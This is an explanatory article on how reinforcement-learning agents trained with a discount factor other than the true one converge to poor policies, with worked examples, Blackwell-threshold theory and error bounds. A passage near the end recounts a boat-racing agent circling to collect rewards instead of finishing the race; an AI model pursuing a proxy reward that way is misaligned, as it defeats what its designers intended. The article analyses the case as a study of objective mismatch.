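# Training with a discount factor other than the true one: how reinforcement learning converges to policies that are poor by the intended objective

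## The objective used in training and the objective intended

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. Reward is a number the agent receives after every action, such as points in a video game, metres walked by a simulated robot, or the negative of a repair's cost. An action can lead to reward long after the agent takes it, so the designers have to decide how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Most algorithms use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

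People often train on a discounted sum of rewards when they care about a different objective. Those who train a walking robot, for example, want it to walk far and score it on the whole distance. They use a discount factor because it makes learning easier, but the algorithm then looks for the best behaviour by a measure that differs from the measure of success. Sometimes the same behaviour is best by both measures and the substitution does no harm, but in other cases an algorithm can maximise the discounted sum perfectly and still converge to behaviour that is poor by the intended measure.

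### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving from s to s′ under that action. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

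A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted or undiscounted sum of rewards from a given time onwards. The value function v(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π, and an optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state. Optimality therefore depends on the discount factor. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that if the same algorithm runs with two discount factors, it is unclear which of the two optimal policies is better.

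Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, give an example small enough to work out by hand. The agent has one real choice, in the starting state, among three actions. The first leads to two steps without reward and then 2 per step for ever. The second leads to five empty steps and then 10 per step, the third to six empty steps and then 11 per step. A policy here is just a choice among the three. To rank them one needs a criterion, and three are in common use. Writing r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the successive rewards, and E for the expected value, they are:

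- total reward: E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …], up to the end of the task
- discounted reward: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with γ below 1
- average reward, or gain: the limit of (1/n) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁] as n grows without bound

The table applies them to the example. The survey gives the figures for five steps and for γ = 0.9, and the other figures follow from the same rewards.

| Criterion | First action | Second action | Third action | Best |
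|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 5 steps | 6 | 0 | 0 | first |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.34 | first |
| Discounted, γ = 0.8 | 6.4 | 16.4 | 14.4 | second |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 | second |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 196 | 951 | 1,036 | third |
| Total over 1,000 steps | 1,996 | 9,950 | 10,934 | third |
| Average per step | 2 | 10 | 11 | third |

(The survey's text names the second action as best over 1,000 steps. Its own rewards favour the third.)

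The third action overtakes the second once 11γ⁶ exceeds 10γ⁵, which happens when γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. From there up to 1, the discounted criterion and the average agree. Every finite Markov decision process has such a point, called the Blackwell threshold, though it may lie very close to 1. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the average reward. The average has a drawback too, which Kaelbling and colleagues also mention. Reward from any finite number of early steps does not affect it, so two policies with the same long-run rate tie even if one earns far more reward in its first hundred steps.

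### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The weights γᵗ sum to 1/(1 − γ). This sum, called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

The horizon is only approximate, because rewards beyond it still carry some weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The weight falls to 0.0066 at 500 steps and 0.00004 at 1,000. It halves every 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and every 693 steps at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99 the first 459 steps hold 99% of the total weight, so one could defend several hundred steps as the practical reach, but not a thousand.

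### Discounting in the task and discounting in the algorithm

Some tasks have a built-in discount factor. If the reward is income and the interest rate is i per step, then γ = 1/(1 + i), the value today of a unit of income received one step from now. A task also has a built-in discount factor if there is a constant risk of it ending at each step.

The second case deserves working through, because it gives the discounted return an exact meaning. Suppose that after every step the process ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the state and whatever the agent does. The agent collects r₀ for certain. It collects r₁ only if the process survives one draw, which has probability γ, and r₂ only if it survives two, which has probability γ². In general it collects rₜ with probability γᵗ. The expected plain total is then

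E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

which is the discounted return of the same policy in a process that never ends. The expected number of steps before the end is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the effective horizon is also the mean lifetime. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, add a caution: the risk has to be the same everywhere. If a robot falls more often when it runs faster, its risk of stopping depends on its actions, and a single γ no longer captures it.

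Discounting of either kind is inherent to the task. Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting artificial when the task contains no such feature and the designer adds γ as part of the solution method. By the termination identity, training at γ = 0.99 on a task with no risk of termination optimizes the agent as if it faced a 1% chance of shutdown at every step. At that rate, only about 4 runs in 100,000 last for 1,000 steps.

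The oldest reason designers train with a discount factor other than the true one is that a factor γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite. In a task that never ends, a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have an infinite undiscounted total, so we can't rank them by their totals. With γ below 1 and no reward larger than R, no return exceeds R/(1 − γ).

The Bellman update, the central step in most value-based methods, replaces the current estimate v(s) with the largest value, over the available actions, of r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′)]. If two sets of estimates differ by at most some amount, then after one update of every state they differ by at most γ times that amount. This property, called contraction, guarantees that repeated updates from any starting guess converge to the one correct set of values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists finite returns and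 this contraction as the mathematical advantages of discounting. The corresponding average-reward update lacks this guarantee, and the basic procedure may never converge.

Discounting also lowers variance. A sampled return includes the randomness of every later step, so giving distant rewards less weight reduces the noise they add, which helps most when data are limited. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) starts from an undiscounted problem, introduces γ only to reduce variance, and explicitly accepts the resulting bias. It describes bias as the worse problem, because more samples can compensate for variance, while a biased method can converge to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

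Finally, learning converges faster with a lower discount factor. The contraction bound on the error falls to a hundredth of its starting size after 44 rounds of updates at γ = 0.9, after 459 at γ = 0.99 and after about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. A similar pattern appears with neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust a setting of a genetic algorithm while it ran. The default γ = 0.99 gave the most stable learning, and larger values tended to produce worse results, although they should have helped with the long horizon.

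The discount factor has changed from part of the task description to a setting of the algorithm. Zhao (2025) writes in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that it should ideally come from the task, but that people who train neural networks lower it for stability even when their objective has no discounting.

### One hundred steps against one thousand

The standard example is a set of simulated robots that learn to walk, hop or run in the physics engine MuJoCo. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which policies are trained with γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, but scored on the total undiscounted reward over 1,000 steps. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) likewise treats the 1,000-step limit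 as standard practice and the undiscounted return as the measure most practitioners use. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) still runs three of these robots, Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, for a fixed 1,000 steps.

If a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, the first 100 steps supply 10% of its score and 63% of its discounted return from the start. The last 500 steps supply half of the score but less than 1% of that discounted return.

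Such a robot keeps pursuing reward after step 100, because discounting always starts from the current step. At step 500, the reward of step 501 still has a weight of 0.99. But γ = 0.99 gives little weight to an action's consequences several hundred steps later. A gait that covers ground well over the next hundred steps probably also does so over a thousand, which may be part of why the practice does so little visible harm on these tasks. It is more likely to do harm in a task where giving up some reward early leads to a larger reward at step 600.

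Tang and colleagues report that raising γ until the horizons match rarely works well. They suspect that estimates become noisier or that the differences between the values of good and bad actions shrink. For 1,000 steps, matching the horizons means setting γ to 0.999, which leaves even the last reward a weight of about 0.37. Castro instead asks researchers to report the discount factors used in both training and evaluation. The evaluation factor is normally 1 for the Atari video games that serve as a common benchmark.

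### What the agent earns by the true objective

The true objective is the quantity that the designers want maximised. Its discount factor is γ_true, which is 1 for an undiscounted total, and the discount factor in the algorithm is γ_train. The shortfall from training at γ_train is the difference between the best attainable return under the true objective and the return the trained agent gets under it. This shortfall depends partly on the task and partly on the algorithm, which may not find the best policy even for γ_train. Zhang and colleagues note that common programs apply the discount in one part of their update and drop it in another.

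Whether discounting changes the ranking of policies can depend on small details of the task, such as when episodes end. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that receive a single reward at the end of an episode if they have met their goal. When every episode lasts exactly H steps, discounting multiplies every policy's chance of success by the same γᴴ, so the ranking doesn't change. When success ends the episode early, discounting favours policies that succeed sooner. At γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time at step 100 has a discounted return of 0.29, while one that always succeeds at step 200 has a return of 0.13. Discounting therefore ranks the less reliable policy higher, which may suit someone who values speed but not someone who wants the highest chance of success.

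A short-sighted policy does not prove that the discount factor caused it. *Planning or Learning* (2026), a study of maintenance for several machines at once, reports that agents trained with the deep Q-network algorithm saved on upkeep, which led to breakdowns later. It suggests that a mismatch between the discount factor and the horizon was the reason, but calls this a plausible heuristic explanation without formal proof. Raising γ to 0.999 left the behaviour much the same. Either the longer horizon was still too short or difficult to learn, or the cause was something else.

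The discount factor used in training can be either too low or too high. In the three-action example, suppose the designers want the total reward over 1,000 steps. An agent trained at γ = 0.9 picks the second action and forgoes 9% of the attainable reward, while one trained at γ = 0.5 picks the first and forgoes 82%. Suppose instead that the process has a 20% chance of ending at every step, so that γ_true = 0.8. An agent trained at γ = 0.99 then picks the third action, which earns 14.4, when the second would have earned 16.4. It loses 12% because the process often ends before the later rewards arrive.

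## Exact analysis of small decision problems

In the three-action example, an agent trained at γ = 0.5 lost 82% of the attainable reward. In a task that looks much the same, the loss can reach 99%. Small tasks like these are good evidence because anyone can compute the best policy for every value of γ by hand. The calculation involves no noise, limited data or neural networks, so the entire loss is due to the discount factor.

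### A small reward nearby and a large one far away

*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes a chain of states with a distraction at its start. In the first state, the agent can either stay and collect a small reward ε at every step, or walk H unrewarded steps along the chain to a last state that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays there.

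The discounted value of staying for ever is

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

An agent that walks receives its first reward after H steps, when the weight has fallen to γᴴ, so the value of walking is

γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ)

The denominators are the same, so staying is better exactly when ε exceeds γᴴ. Staying for k steps and then leaving can't beat the better of the two options, because its value is their weighted average, (1 − γᵏ) times the value of staying plus γᵏ times the value of walking. An agent for which staying is better faces the same choice at the next step, so it never leaves.

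With H = 500 and ε = 0.01, the agent switches from staying to walking at γ = 0.01^(1/500), or about 0.9908. At γ = 0.99, staying has a discounted return of 1.00 and walking 0.66, so the agent stays and earns 0.01 per step, a hundredth of the attainable average. At γ = 0.991, walking returns 1.21 and staying 1.11, so the agent walks, though few people would think of the two settings as different. By the undiscounted total, walking is better in any run longer than 505 steps, and over 1,000 steps it collects 500 while staying collects 10.

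The damage also depends on where the agent starts. If the agent can walk in both directions and has γ = 0.99, it continues to the end when it starts 21 or more steps along the chain, but turns back when it starts nearer to the distraction.

The agent switches at an effective horizon of only 109 steps, although the large reward is 500 steps away. The distraction is so weak that the agent prefers the distant reward even when discounting reduces its weight to just over 1%. In general, the required effective horizon is roughly H/ln(1/ε), so it grows in proportion to the distance and also grows as the distraction gets better. The table gives the value of γ at which the agent switches from staying to walking.

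| Steps to the large reward | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.986 |
| 500 | 0.9908 | 0.9954 | 0.9986 |
| 5,000 | 0.99908 | 0.99954 | 0.99986 |

With ε = 0.5, the agent needs a horizon about 1.4 times the distance. A mistake then does less harm, because staying gives up only half of the attainable average reward.

A training discount factor that is too high does as much damage on the same chain. Suppose the process ends with probability 5% after every step, so that γ_true = 0.95. Staying is then worth 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, while walking is worth only 0.95⁵⁰⁰/0.05, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the process lasts 500 steps with a probability of about 7 in a trillion. An agent trained at γ = 0.999 walks anyway, because 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61 is greater than 0.01, and it loses almost all of the attainable return. At the true discount factor, walking is better only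 if it takes 89 steps or fewer.

### Why a higher discount factor can give a worse choice

In the chain, the agent's choice switches only once as γ rises, so raising γ can only improve that choice if the designers care about the long-run average. But in a choice with three rewards, a training discount factor closer to the true one can produce a worse policy.

Suppose the agent can accept or decline an offer. Declining pays nothing. Accepting pays 9 now, costs 28 at the next step and pays 20 at the step after that. The undiscounted total is 9 − 28 + 20 = 1, so an agent that is meant to maximise the total should accept. Under discounting, accepting beats declining by

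9 − 28γ + 20γ²

This expression is zero at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, negative between them and positive outside them. At γ = 0.3 it equals 2.4 and the agent rightly accepts. At γ = 0.8 it equals −0.6 and the agent wrongly declines. At γ = 0.95 it equals 0.45 and the agent accepts again.

The agent with γ = 0.3 chooses correctly by luck. It discounts the cost of 28 to 8.4 and the final 20 to 1.8, so the immediate 9 determines its choice. The agent with γ = 0.8 chooses wrongly because it still counts the cost as 22.4 but counts the payment that makes up for it as only 12.8. A designer who compared the true scores for 0.3 and 0.8 would conclude that the lower value is better, and might never try 0.95.

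Richard Smallwood proved in 1966 that for every finite Markov decision process, the range of γ from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many intervals, with a single policy optimal within each. *What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, restates the theorem with two further properties. The optimal policies of neighbouring intervals differ in only one state, and at the boundary both policies have the same value in every state. The three-action example has three intervals, with boundaries at about 0.58 and 0.91. The offer also has three intervals, but accepting is optimal in both the first and the last. As Dewanto and Gallagher note, Smallwood also observed that a policy can be optimal on intervals that do not touch.

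Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use the theorem in reverse. They start from a policy and a full description of the task, and compute every discount factor for which that policy is optimal. Their procedure goes through all the policies that differ from the given one in a single state. For each, it solves a polynomial equation to find the discount factors at which the two policies have equal value, then checks the intervals between the solutions. The policy that accepts the offer is optimal for discount factors up to 0.5 and from 0.9 upwards. So a correct choice does not establish that the agent's horizon was long enough for the task. An agent that chose correctly by luck could fail on the next task.

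### Blackwell optimality

The last of Smallwood's intervals, which reaches up to 1, matters most to designers who want a high total or average reward. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that such an interval exists. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some value below 1 such that it is optimal for every discount factor between that value and 1. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. It is about 0.9908 for the chain with H = 500 and ε = 0.01, and 0.9 for the offer. Denis proposes calling any γ below the threshold myopic. On the chain, γ = 0.99 leads to exactly the same behaviour as γ = 0, the only value usually called myopic.

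The proof that a threshold exists takes only a few steps. Fix a policy, and write its transition probabilities as a matrix P and its expected rewards as a vector r. The value of a state is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so the vector of values v satisfies

v = r + γPv, and therefore v = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix. Cramer's rule, which solves linear equations with determinants, turns every entry of v into a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The denominator is never zero for γ between 0 and 1. The difference between the values of two policies in a given state is then also a ratio of polynomials, and unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many points. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and one of them is always optimal. There are therefore finitely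 many values of γ at which any two of these policies change places. Above the largest such value below 1, the ranking stays the same.

The argument requires a finite number of states. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, point out that counterexamples exist with infinitely many states unless one adds further assumptions. A task could, for instance, contain a distracting chain of every length, each with its own starting state. Whatever γ the designer picks, some chain is long enough that staying is better, so no threshold below 1 works for the whole task.

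An expansion of the discounted value shows what happens as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher give it in the form

discounted value = g/(1 − γ) + b + (a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1)

Here g is the gain, or average reward per step, and b is the bias, the total amount by which the rewards exceed or fall short of that average. An agent that walks down the chain has a gain of 1. Its bias is −500 because it misses a reward of 1 on each of 500 steps. The table shows how the parts add up.

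| γ | Gain term | Bias | Remainder | Value of walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | −500 | 400.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | −500 | 106.4 | 606.4 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | −500 | 12.3 | 9,512.3 |

When γ is close enough to 1, the gain term dominates the discounted value, and the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest discounted value. In this case γ = 0.99 is not close enough, because the remainder is still larger than the gain term. Multiplying the discounted value by 1 − γ can therefore give a poor estimate of the average reward. How close γ must be to 1 for a good estimate depends on the task.

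When γ is close to 1, policies with the same gain are ranked by their bias, those with the same bias are ranked by the next term, and so on. In 1969 Arthur Veinott turned this ranking into a series of increasingly strict criteria, all of which a Blackwell-optimal policy satisfies. Blackwell optimality therefore also depends on early rewards, which the average ignores. Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state task in which both available policies collect a total of 2 and then nothing more. The policies tie on the average and on the total, but only the one that collects its reward sooner is Blackwell optimal. Someone who wants the highest total would accept either. A γ below the threshold therefore does not always lead to a worse policy by the true objective, since its only error may be in how it breaks a tie that the designers do not care about.

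In limited-precision arithmetic, a γ extremely close to 1 makes the gain term so large that the smaller terms are lost to rounding. Dewanto and Gallagher conclude that an algorithm that must find a Blackwell-optimal policy needs a γ above the threshold but below an upper limit that depends on the implementation.

### How close to 1 the threshold can lie

On the distracting chain, the required horizon grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. When chance is involved, a few states can require a far longer horizon. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds for games in which each state belongs to one of two players, who chooses the action there. An ordinary Markov decision process is the one-player case. One of the proofs uses a ladder-like task, written with costs in the paper and with rewards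 here.

At the foot of the ladder, the agent can rest for nothing or pay a fee K to try to climb. Each rung succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the foot. After n − 1 successes in a row it reaches the top, where it earns 1 per step for ever. The ladder has n states in all. One attempt succeeds with probability 1/Mⁿ⁻¹, and the top is then worth γⁿ⁻¹/(1 − γ) from the moment the agent paid the fee. Climbing therefore beats resting exactly when

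γⁿ⁻¹/(1 − γ) > K · Mⁿ⁻¹

Since γⁿ⁻¹ is below 1, the effective horizon must exceed K · Mⁿ⁻¹. With a success probability of 1/10 and a fee of 3, that is 300,000 steps for six states and 30 billion for eleven. The ladder takes a long time to climb even with few states. An agent that keeps trying on the six-state version needs about 111,000 steps on average to reach the top. By the long-run average it should keep trying, since it is certain to get there eventually.

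Allamigeon and colleagues also limit how bad such tasks can get. They show that the threshold is always a root of a polynomial that compares two policies which differ in one state, the same relation that holds between neighbours in Smallwood's partition. They write these polynomials in terms of an interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is close to 0 when γ is close to 1. The coefficients are whole numbers, and none of them is larger in size than

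B = 2W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C

where W is the largest reward in absolute value (all rewards being whole numbers), M is the common denominator of the transition probabilities and C is the largest binomial coefficient of order n + 1. By a classical bound of Cauchy's, a polynomial with such coefficients has no positive root below 1/(1 + B). The effective horizon at the threshold equals 1 + 1/ρ, so it can't exceed B + 2.

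Adding 1 to every reward in the six-state ladder changes no ranking and makes the rewards −2, 1 and 2. Then W = 2, M = 10, C = 35 and B is 14 million. The most demanding six-state task with numbers of this size therefore needs a horizon between 300,000 and 14 million steps, and both bounds grow at least tenfold with each extra state.

These bounds improve greatly on earlier ones. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues quote a general bound by Gurvich and Miltersen that allows a horizon above 10⁸² for six states and numbers up to 10. Grand-Clément and Petrik had already used the roots of comparison polynomials in 2023. Allamigeon and colleagues get smaller polynomials because they compare only neighbouring policies, whereas earlier work compared all pairs.

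Deterministic tasks are easier if the designers only want the best average reward. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result that an effective horizon of 8Wn³ is then always enough. This bound is loose. For the chain with H = 500 and rewards rescaled to 1 and 100, it gives a horizon of 100 billion steps, although 109 are enough. Full Blackwell optimality also requires the policy to break every tie correctly, so in some deterministic tasks the required horizon grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states.

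Setting γ above such a bound and running an ordinary discounted algorithm would be correct but rarely practical. When the agent has to learn the rewards and transition probabilities from experience, the resources some methods need grow with the cube of the effective horizon, and the cube of 300,000 is 2.7 × 10¹⁶.

### No discount factor is safe for every task

Blackwell's theorem gives a threshold for each task, but Denis shows that no single value of γ works for all tasks, even within the simple family of distracting chains. If D is the distance between the two rewards, r is the distracting reward and R is the large one, the threshold is (r/R)^(1/D). A designer who knows all three numbers can compute it. If one is unknown, then for any γ the designer picks, there is a chain that matches the two known numbers and on which the agent stays with the distraction.

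Take γ = 0.999, which is already high by current standards. If the rewards are 0.01 and 1 but the distance is unknown, a chain of 4,603 steps defeats it. If the distance is 500 and the large reward is 1, a distraction of 0.61 does. If the distance is 500 and the distraction is 0.01, a large reward of 0.016 is small enough for the agent to ignore. (Denis describes the distraction as much smaller than the large reward, but the argument needs it only to be smaller.)

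The agent loses 99% of the attainable average in the first of these failures, but less than 40% in the other two. It stays only if r/R is at least γᴰ, so the fraction it loses cannot exceed 1 − γᴰ. A designer who knows that nothing important lies more than 500 steps away can therefore limit the loss on such chains to 10% by setting γ to about 0.9998, whatever the rewards are. The problem becomes serious when that distance is unknown. Denis's preprint, which he marks as work in progress, does not draw this distinction.

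Just above the threshold, the two policies have almost the same value. In an experiment by Denis, a learning algorithm ended up with the wrong policy there, even though γ was high enough for the right one to be optimal.

### Tasks with cycles

In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue that if an agent can move in a cycle, raising γ may fail to close the gap between the discounted and the total return, however close γ gets to 1. This seems to contradict Blackwell's theorem.

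Their example has two ordinary states and a terminal state. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1. From the second state, the agent can move to the terminal state for another reward of −1, or return to the first for a reward of γ. It can also wait in the first state for a reward of −1 per step, but this is never optimal. Starting from the first state, an agent that leaves has a total return of −2, while an agent that cycles between the two states forever loses 1 − γ per cycle, so its total return falls without limit. The discounted return is −1 − γ for leaving and −1 for cycling. For every γ between 0 and 1, maximizing the discounted return therefore selects the policy with the worst total return.

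The calculation is correct, but one of the rewards is γ itself, so the task changes whenever the designer changes the discount factor. Blackwell's theorem is about a task with fixed rewards. Replace the reward for returning with a fixed number c below 1. The value of going round is then (cγ − 1)/(1 − γ²), and some algebra shows that leaving wins when

γ² + γ > 1 + c

The right-hand side is below 2, so a γ close enough to 1 always satisfies the condition. The threshold is about 0.966 for c = 0.9 and about 0.997 for c = 0.99. If c equals γ, the condition becomes γ² > 1, which no discount factor satisfies. The example works because the threshold rises with γ and always exceeds it. It shows that every γ fails on some task with a cycle, which is the same kind of result as Denis's, but not that there is a single task on which every γ fails.

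Yin and colleagues also support the claim with a bound on the gap between the two objectives. One term of the bound is proportional to the maximum length of a trajectory times 1 − γ, and training can't reduce it. If a task has cycles, a trajectory can go on for ever and the bound becomes infinite. But an infinite bound allows a gap of any size, including zero, so this part of the argument shows only that their method gives no guarantee for such tasks. Even so, if the penalty for a lap is very small, the threshold lies very close to 1, and a designer who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.995 may see no improvement.

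Two proposed corrections leave γ unchanged. The simpler one changes the value of the terminal state, which algorithms normally set to zero. In the example, the new value is 2/γ. Leaving is then worth −1 + γ from the first state, which beats the −1 for going round, so the agent leaves. The designers still score the agent on the original rewards. Generally, the terminal value should be raised when rewards are negative, to give the agent a reason to finish, and lowered when they are positive, to give it a reason to keep going.

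For deterministic tasks in which every step brings the same reward, a suitable terminal value, such as the usual zero, provably makes the discounted and total rankings agree completely. An agent that receives 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, or −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, therefore has the same best policy under any γ above zero. This result is useful because many standard test problems have this form.

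The guarantees are weaker when rewards vary. If all rewards are positive, a low enough terminal value ensures that the agent avoids ending the task. But every policy that never ends the task has an infinite total reward, so all such policies are equally good under the theorem. This correction would not help in the distracting chain, which has no terminal state and only positive or zero rewards. The required terminal values can also be extreme. With rewards between 1 and 2 and γ = 0.99, the theorem requires a terminal value below about −127 in a deterministic task with 25 states, and below about −2.3 million in one with 1,000 states. The condition is sufficient and may well not be necessary, but values that large would swamp everything else a neural network has to learn.

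The other correction is meant for larger problems and changes the rewards that the agent learns from. Yin and colleagues plot the trajectories an agent has collected and find that those with nearly the same discounted return, computed at γ = 0.97, can have very different total returns. Their algorithm sorts the total returns and the discounted returns separately, then matches the two lists so that the trajectory with the highest total gets the highest discounted return. It also stretches the differences among the better trajectories, so that a higher total brings a noticeably higher discounted return. For a new trajectory, it estimates a suitable discounted return by interpolating between the old ones. It then spreads the required adjustment over the rewards along the trajectory, and the agent trains on the altered data. As a result, the same action in the same state can carry different rewards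 in different trajectories, whereas Blackwell's theorem and the other exact results here assume a fixed reward function.

### From worked examples to typical tasks

The calculations above involve no learning, but Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning on a small grid-navigation task with a range of discount factors. Q-learning keeps an estimate for every state-action pair and updates it from experience. They modelled the end of an episode as a jump back to a starting position, so that the agent plays for ever, and measured its success by the average reward per step. The Blackwell threshold in their runs was about 0.83, an effective horizon of only six steps. The algorithm converged to policies with a worse average when γ was below the threshold, and approached the best average when γ was above it, though more slowly as γ increased. The best setting was close to the threshold, where the algorithm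 reached the best average or came near it faster than with a γ close to 1.

The experiment fits the exact analysis well and shows that a threshold need not be close to 1. On that grid, the common default of 0.99 would be safe but slower than necessary. But in three families of small tasks, the threshold varied with the number of states and the size of one of the rewards, in no simple way. Dewanto and Gallagher add that the threshold is hard to compute even when all the transition probabilities are known.

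Exact analysis can't establish where the threshold lies in the tasks that people usually train on. The chain, the offer and the ladder are constructed examples, and the bounds describe the worst task of a given size. Neither shows how common such tasks are in practice. A simulated robot has continuous positions and speeds, so the theorem for finitely many states does not apply to it directly. Most trained neural networks are probably also far from optimal for their own γ, and such policies can be better or worse by the true objective than the optimal policies that the theorems compare.

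OpenAI once trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and the boat circled to collect rewards and never finished the race. OpenAI attributed this to a badly chosen reward function. Denis suggests that it could equally be a distracting chain, with small rewards close by and a large one at the finish. If finishing brings more total reward than circling, a higher γ could have fixed the behaviour. If circling brings more, the boat was maximising the reward OpenAI had specified, and no discount factor close to 1 would have sent it to the finish. Denis does not work out which brings more, and the video of the boat circling would look the same either way.

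## Error bounds and simulations with limited data

The agents in the worked examples knew the rewards and transition probabilities exactly, so a training discount factor other than the true one could never improve their policies. An agent that has to estimate them from a small sample makes errors at any discount factor. Planning far ahead can amplify those errors, so a lower γ_train sometimes gives a better policy by the true objective.

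### How much a lower discount factor can cost

In 2008 Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, put an upper limit on the cost of discounting too heavily. The limit holds when all rewards lie between 0 and R_max and γ_train is below γ_true. A short derivation starts from a single fixed policy. Its value at γ_true exceeds its value at γ_train by

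(γ_true − γ_train)E[r₁] + (γ_true² − γ_train²)E[r₂] + …

No term is negative and no reward exceeds R_max, so the difference lies between 0 and

G = R_max · (1/(1 − γ_true) − 1/(1 − γ_train))

Valuing the best policy for γ_true at γ_train instead lowers its value by at most G. The policy that the agent learns is optimal at γ_train, so it is worth at least as much there. Valuing the learned policy at γ_true instead cannot lower its value, because rewards are never negative. At γ_true, the learned policy is therefore worth at most G less than the best policy.

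With γ_true = 0.99, γ_train = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the bound on the loss is 100 − 20 = 80. This is a weak guarantee because no policy can earn more than 100, and it guarantees nothing if the best policy is worth 80 or less. The guarantee is even weaker for the simulated robots trained at γ = 0.99, where the same argument gives a bound of 900 out of a possible 1,000.

A loss close to the bound of 80 is possible. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 per step for 14 steps and then nothing, while another gives nothing for 14 steps and then 1 per step forever. At the training discount factor, γ = 0.95, the paths are worth 10.2 and 9.8, so the agent takes the first. At the true discount factor, γ = 0.99, they are worth 13 and 87, so the agent loses 74. Nobody can therefore prove a much smaller bound from the two discount factors and R_max alone. But an agent trained at 0.95 may lose far less than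 80 on a particular task, and it loses nothing if every action leads to the same future.

### How limited data changes the calculation

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. The first gives an immediate reward of 1 and the second gives none. Both then lead, with equal probability, either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever or to a state that gives none. The first action is therefore better by exactly 1. The agent doesn't know the probabilities and has tried each action once. In a quarter of cases, the second action led to the good state and the first to the bad one. If the agent treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, it then estimates that the first action is worth 1 and the second γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, so it picks the second. At any γ below 0.5, γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so the agent picks correctly whatever it has observed. With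 γ = 0.99 and 10,000 trials of each action, it would still be wrong about 8% of the time, because it picks the second action whenever that action led to the good state just over one percentage point more often than the first.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, turned this effect into a second term of the bound. Their agent has n observations of every action in every state. It treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and computes the best policy for γ_train. If the rewards are known, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss by the true objective is at most

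G + 2R_max/(1 − γ_train)² · √(ln(2·S·A·Π/δ)/(2n))

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and Π the number of policies that could be optimal at γ_train under some set of transition probabilities.

The second term is the estimation error. The agent estimates the value of an action by averaging n samples, each consisting of a reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A sample can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ_train), so the average is typically wrong by some fraction of that divided by √n. The error recurs at every later step, which multiplies it by the effective horizon again and gives the square in the formula. The agent then picks the policy with the highest estimated value, which tends to favour policies it has overestimated. The more policies it can choose from, the more likely it is to have greatly overestimated one of them, which is why the formula includes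 a logarithm. The factor of 2 allows for the agent underestimating the best policy while overestimating the one it chooses.

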